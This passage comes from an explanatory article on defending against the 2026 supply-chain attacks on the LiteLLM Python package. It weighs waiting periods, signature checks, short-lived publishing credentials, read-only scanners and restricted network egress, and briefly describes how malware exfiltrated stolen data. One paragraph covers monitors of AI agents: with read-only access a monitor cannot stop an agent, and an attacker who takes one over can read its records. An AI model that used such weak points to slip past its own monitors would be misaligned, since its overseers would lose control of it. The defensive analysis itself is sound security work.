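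Pinning delays security fixes until somebody installs them, but it also delays new bugs. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* describes how a routine LiteLLM update in June stopped the company from charging its customers for six and a half days.

A waiting period is less work. PyPI suggests refusing any package less than three days old, which would have blocked all three malicious LiteLLM versions. Companies that update constantly would benefit most. The malicious versions were on PyPI for about 4 hours 16 minutes in total in the first ten months of 2026. A build system that fetched the newest version every hour would have installed malware both times, while a team that updated once a month, at a random moment, had about a 1 in 170 chance of installing any of it.

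Waiting to install new releases also delays urgent fixes, so some update tools skip the wait for security fixes. An attacker might try to disguise a malicious release as a security fix, so a person should check that the fix is real. Waiting also works only if somebody discovers the malware before the wait ends, and the discovery in March was partly luck.

### Signatures and short-lived credentials

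Checking the release's digital signature would have helped in March, when the attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI and no matching release existed on GitHub. In October, LiteLLM's official process built and signed the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, as with the malicious 3CX update of 2023.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The key that LiteLLM exposed in May still worked 136 days later. If it had expired after a day, the October attack could not have started as it did. When a build system publishes a release, PyPI can give it a temporary password that soon expires. This hardly slows a release, though a long job may fail if its credential expires before it finishes. But an attacker who controls the build system can have it request a new password, and the attackers who stole the Commission's key used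 it the same day.

Requiring a person to approve each release with a physical device protects against most stolen tokens, as long as no token can turn off the requirement. This approval step slows every release, which is why LiteLLM had relaxed it.

### Read-only access and local processing

A scanner should be able to read only the code it checks. Running it in a separate environment, as LiteLLM planned to do after March, prevents it from reading the passwords used for publishing but takes more work to set up.

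A monitor that only reads finished logs can have read-only access, but then it can't stop an agent, and an attacker who takes over the monitor can still read every record it can. A gateway needs more access because it sends requests in the customer's name. The customer can still give it separate keys with spending limits, so a thief can't run up an unlimited bill.

Running a monitor on the customer's own systems keeps the monitor's records from the vendor but doesn't protect against a malicious update. Many companies ran LiteLLM themselves, and the March malware searched their computers, while LiteLLM's own cloud service was unaffected.

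A company can reduce this risk by letting its gateway connect only to approved AI providers. This restriction would have blocked the LiteLLM malware from sending stolen data to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The approach is less reliable for build systems, because many of them need access to GitHub. If the Trivy malware could not reach its usual address, it tried to upload the stolen data to the victim's own GitHub account. Restricting connections also means that employees have to wait for approval before they can use a new provider.

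With local processing, the vendor also knows less about who is running its software. In March, LiteLLM had to publish scripts that let customers search their own build records for the malicious versions.
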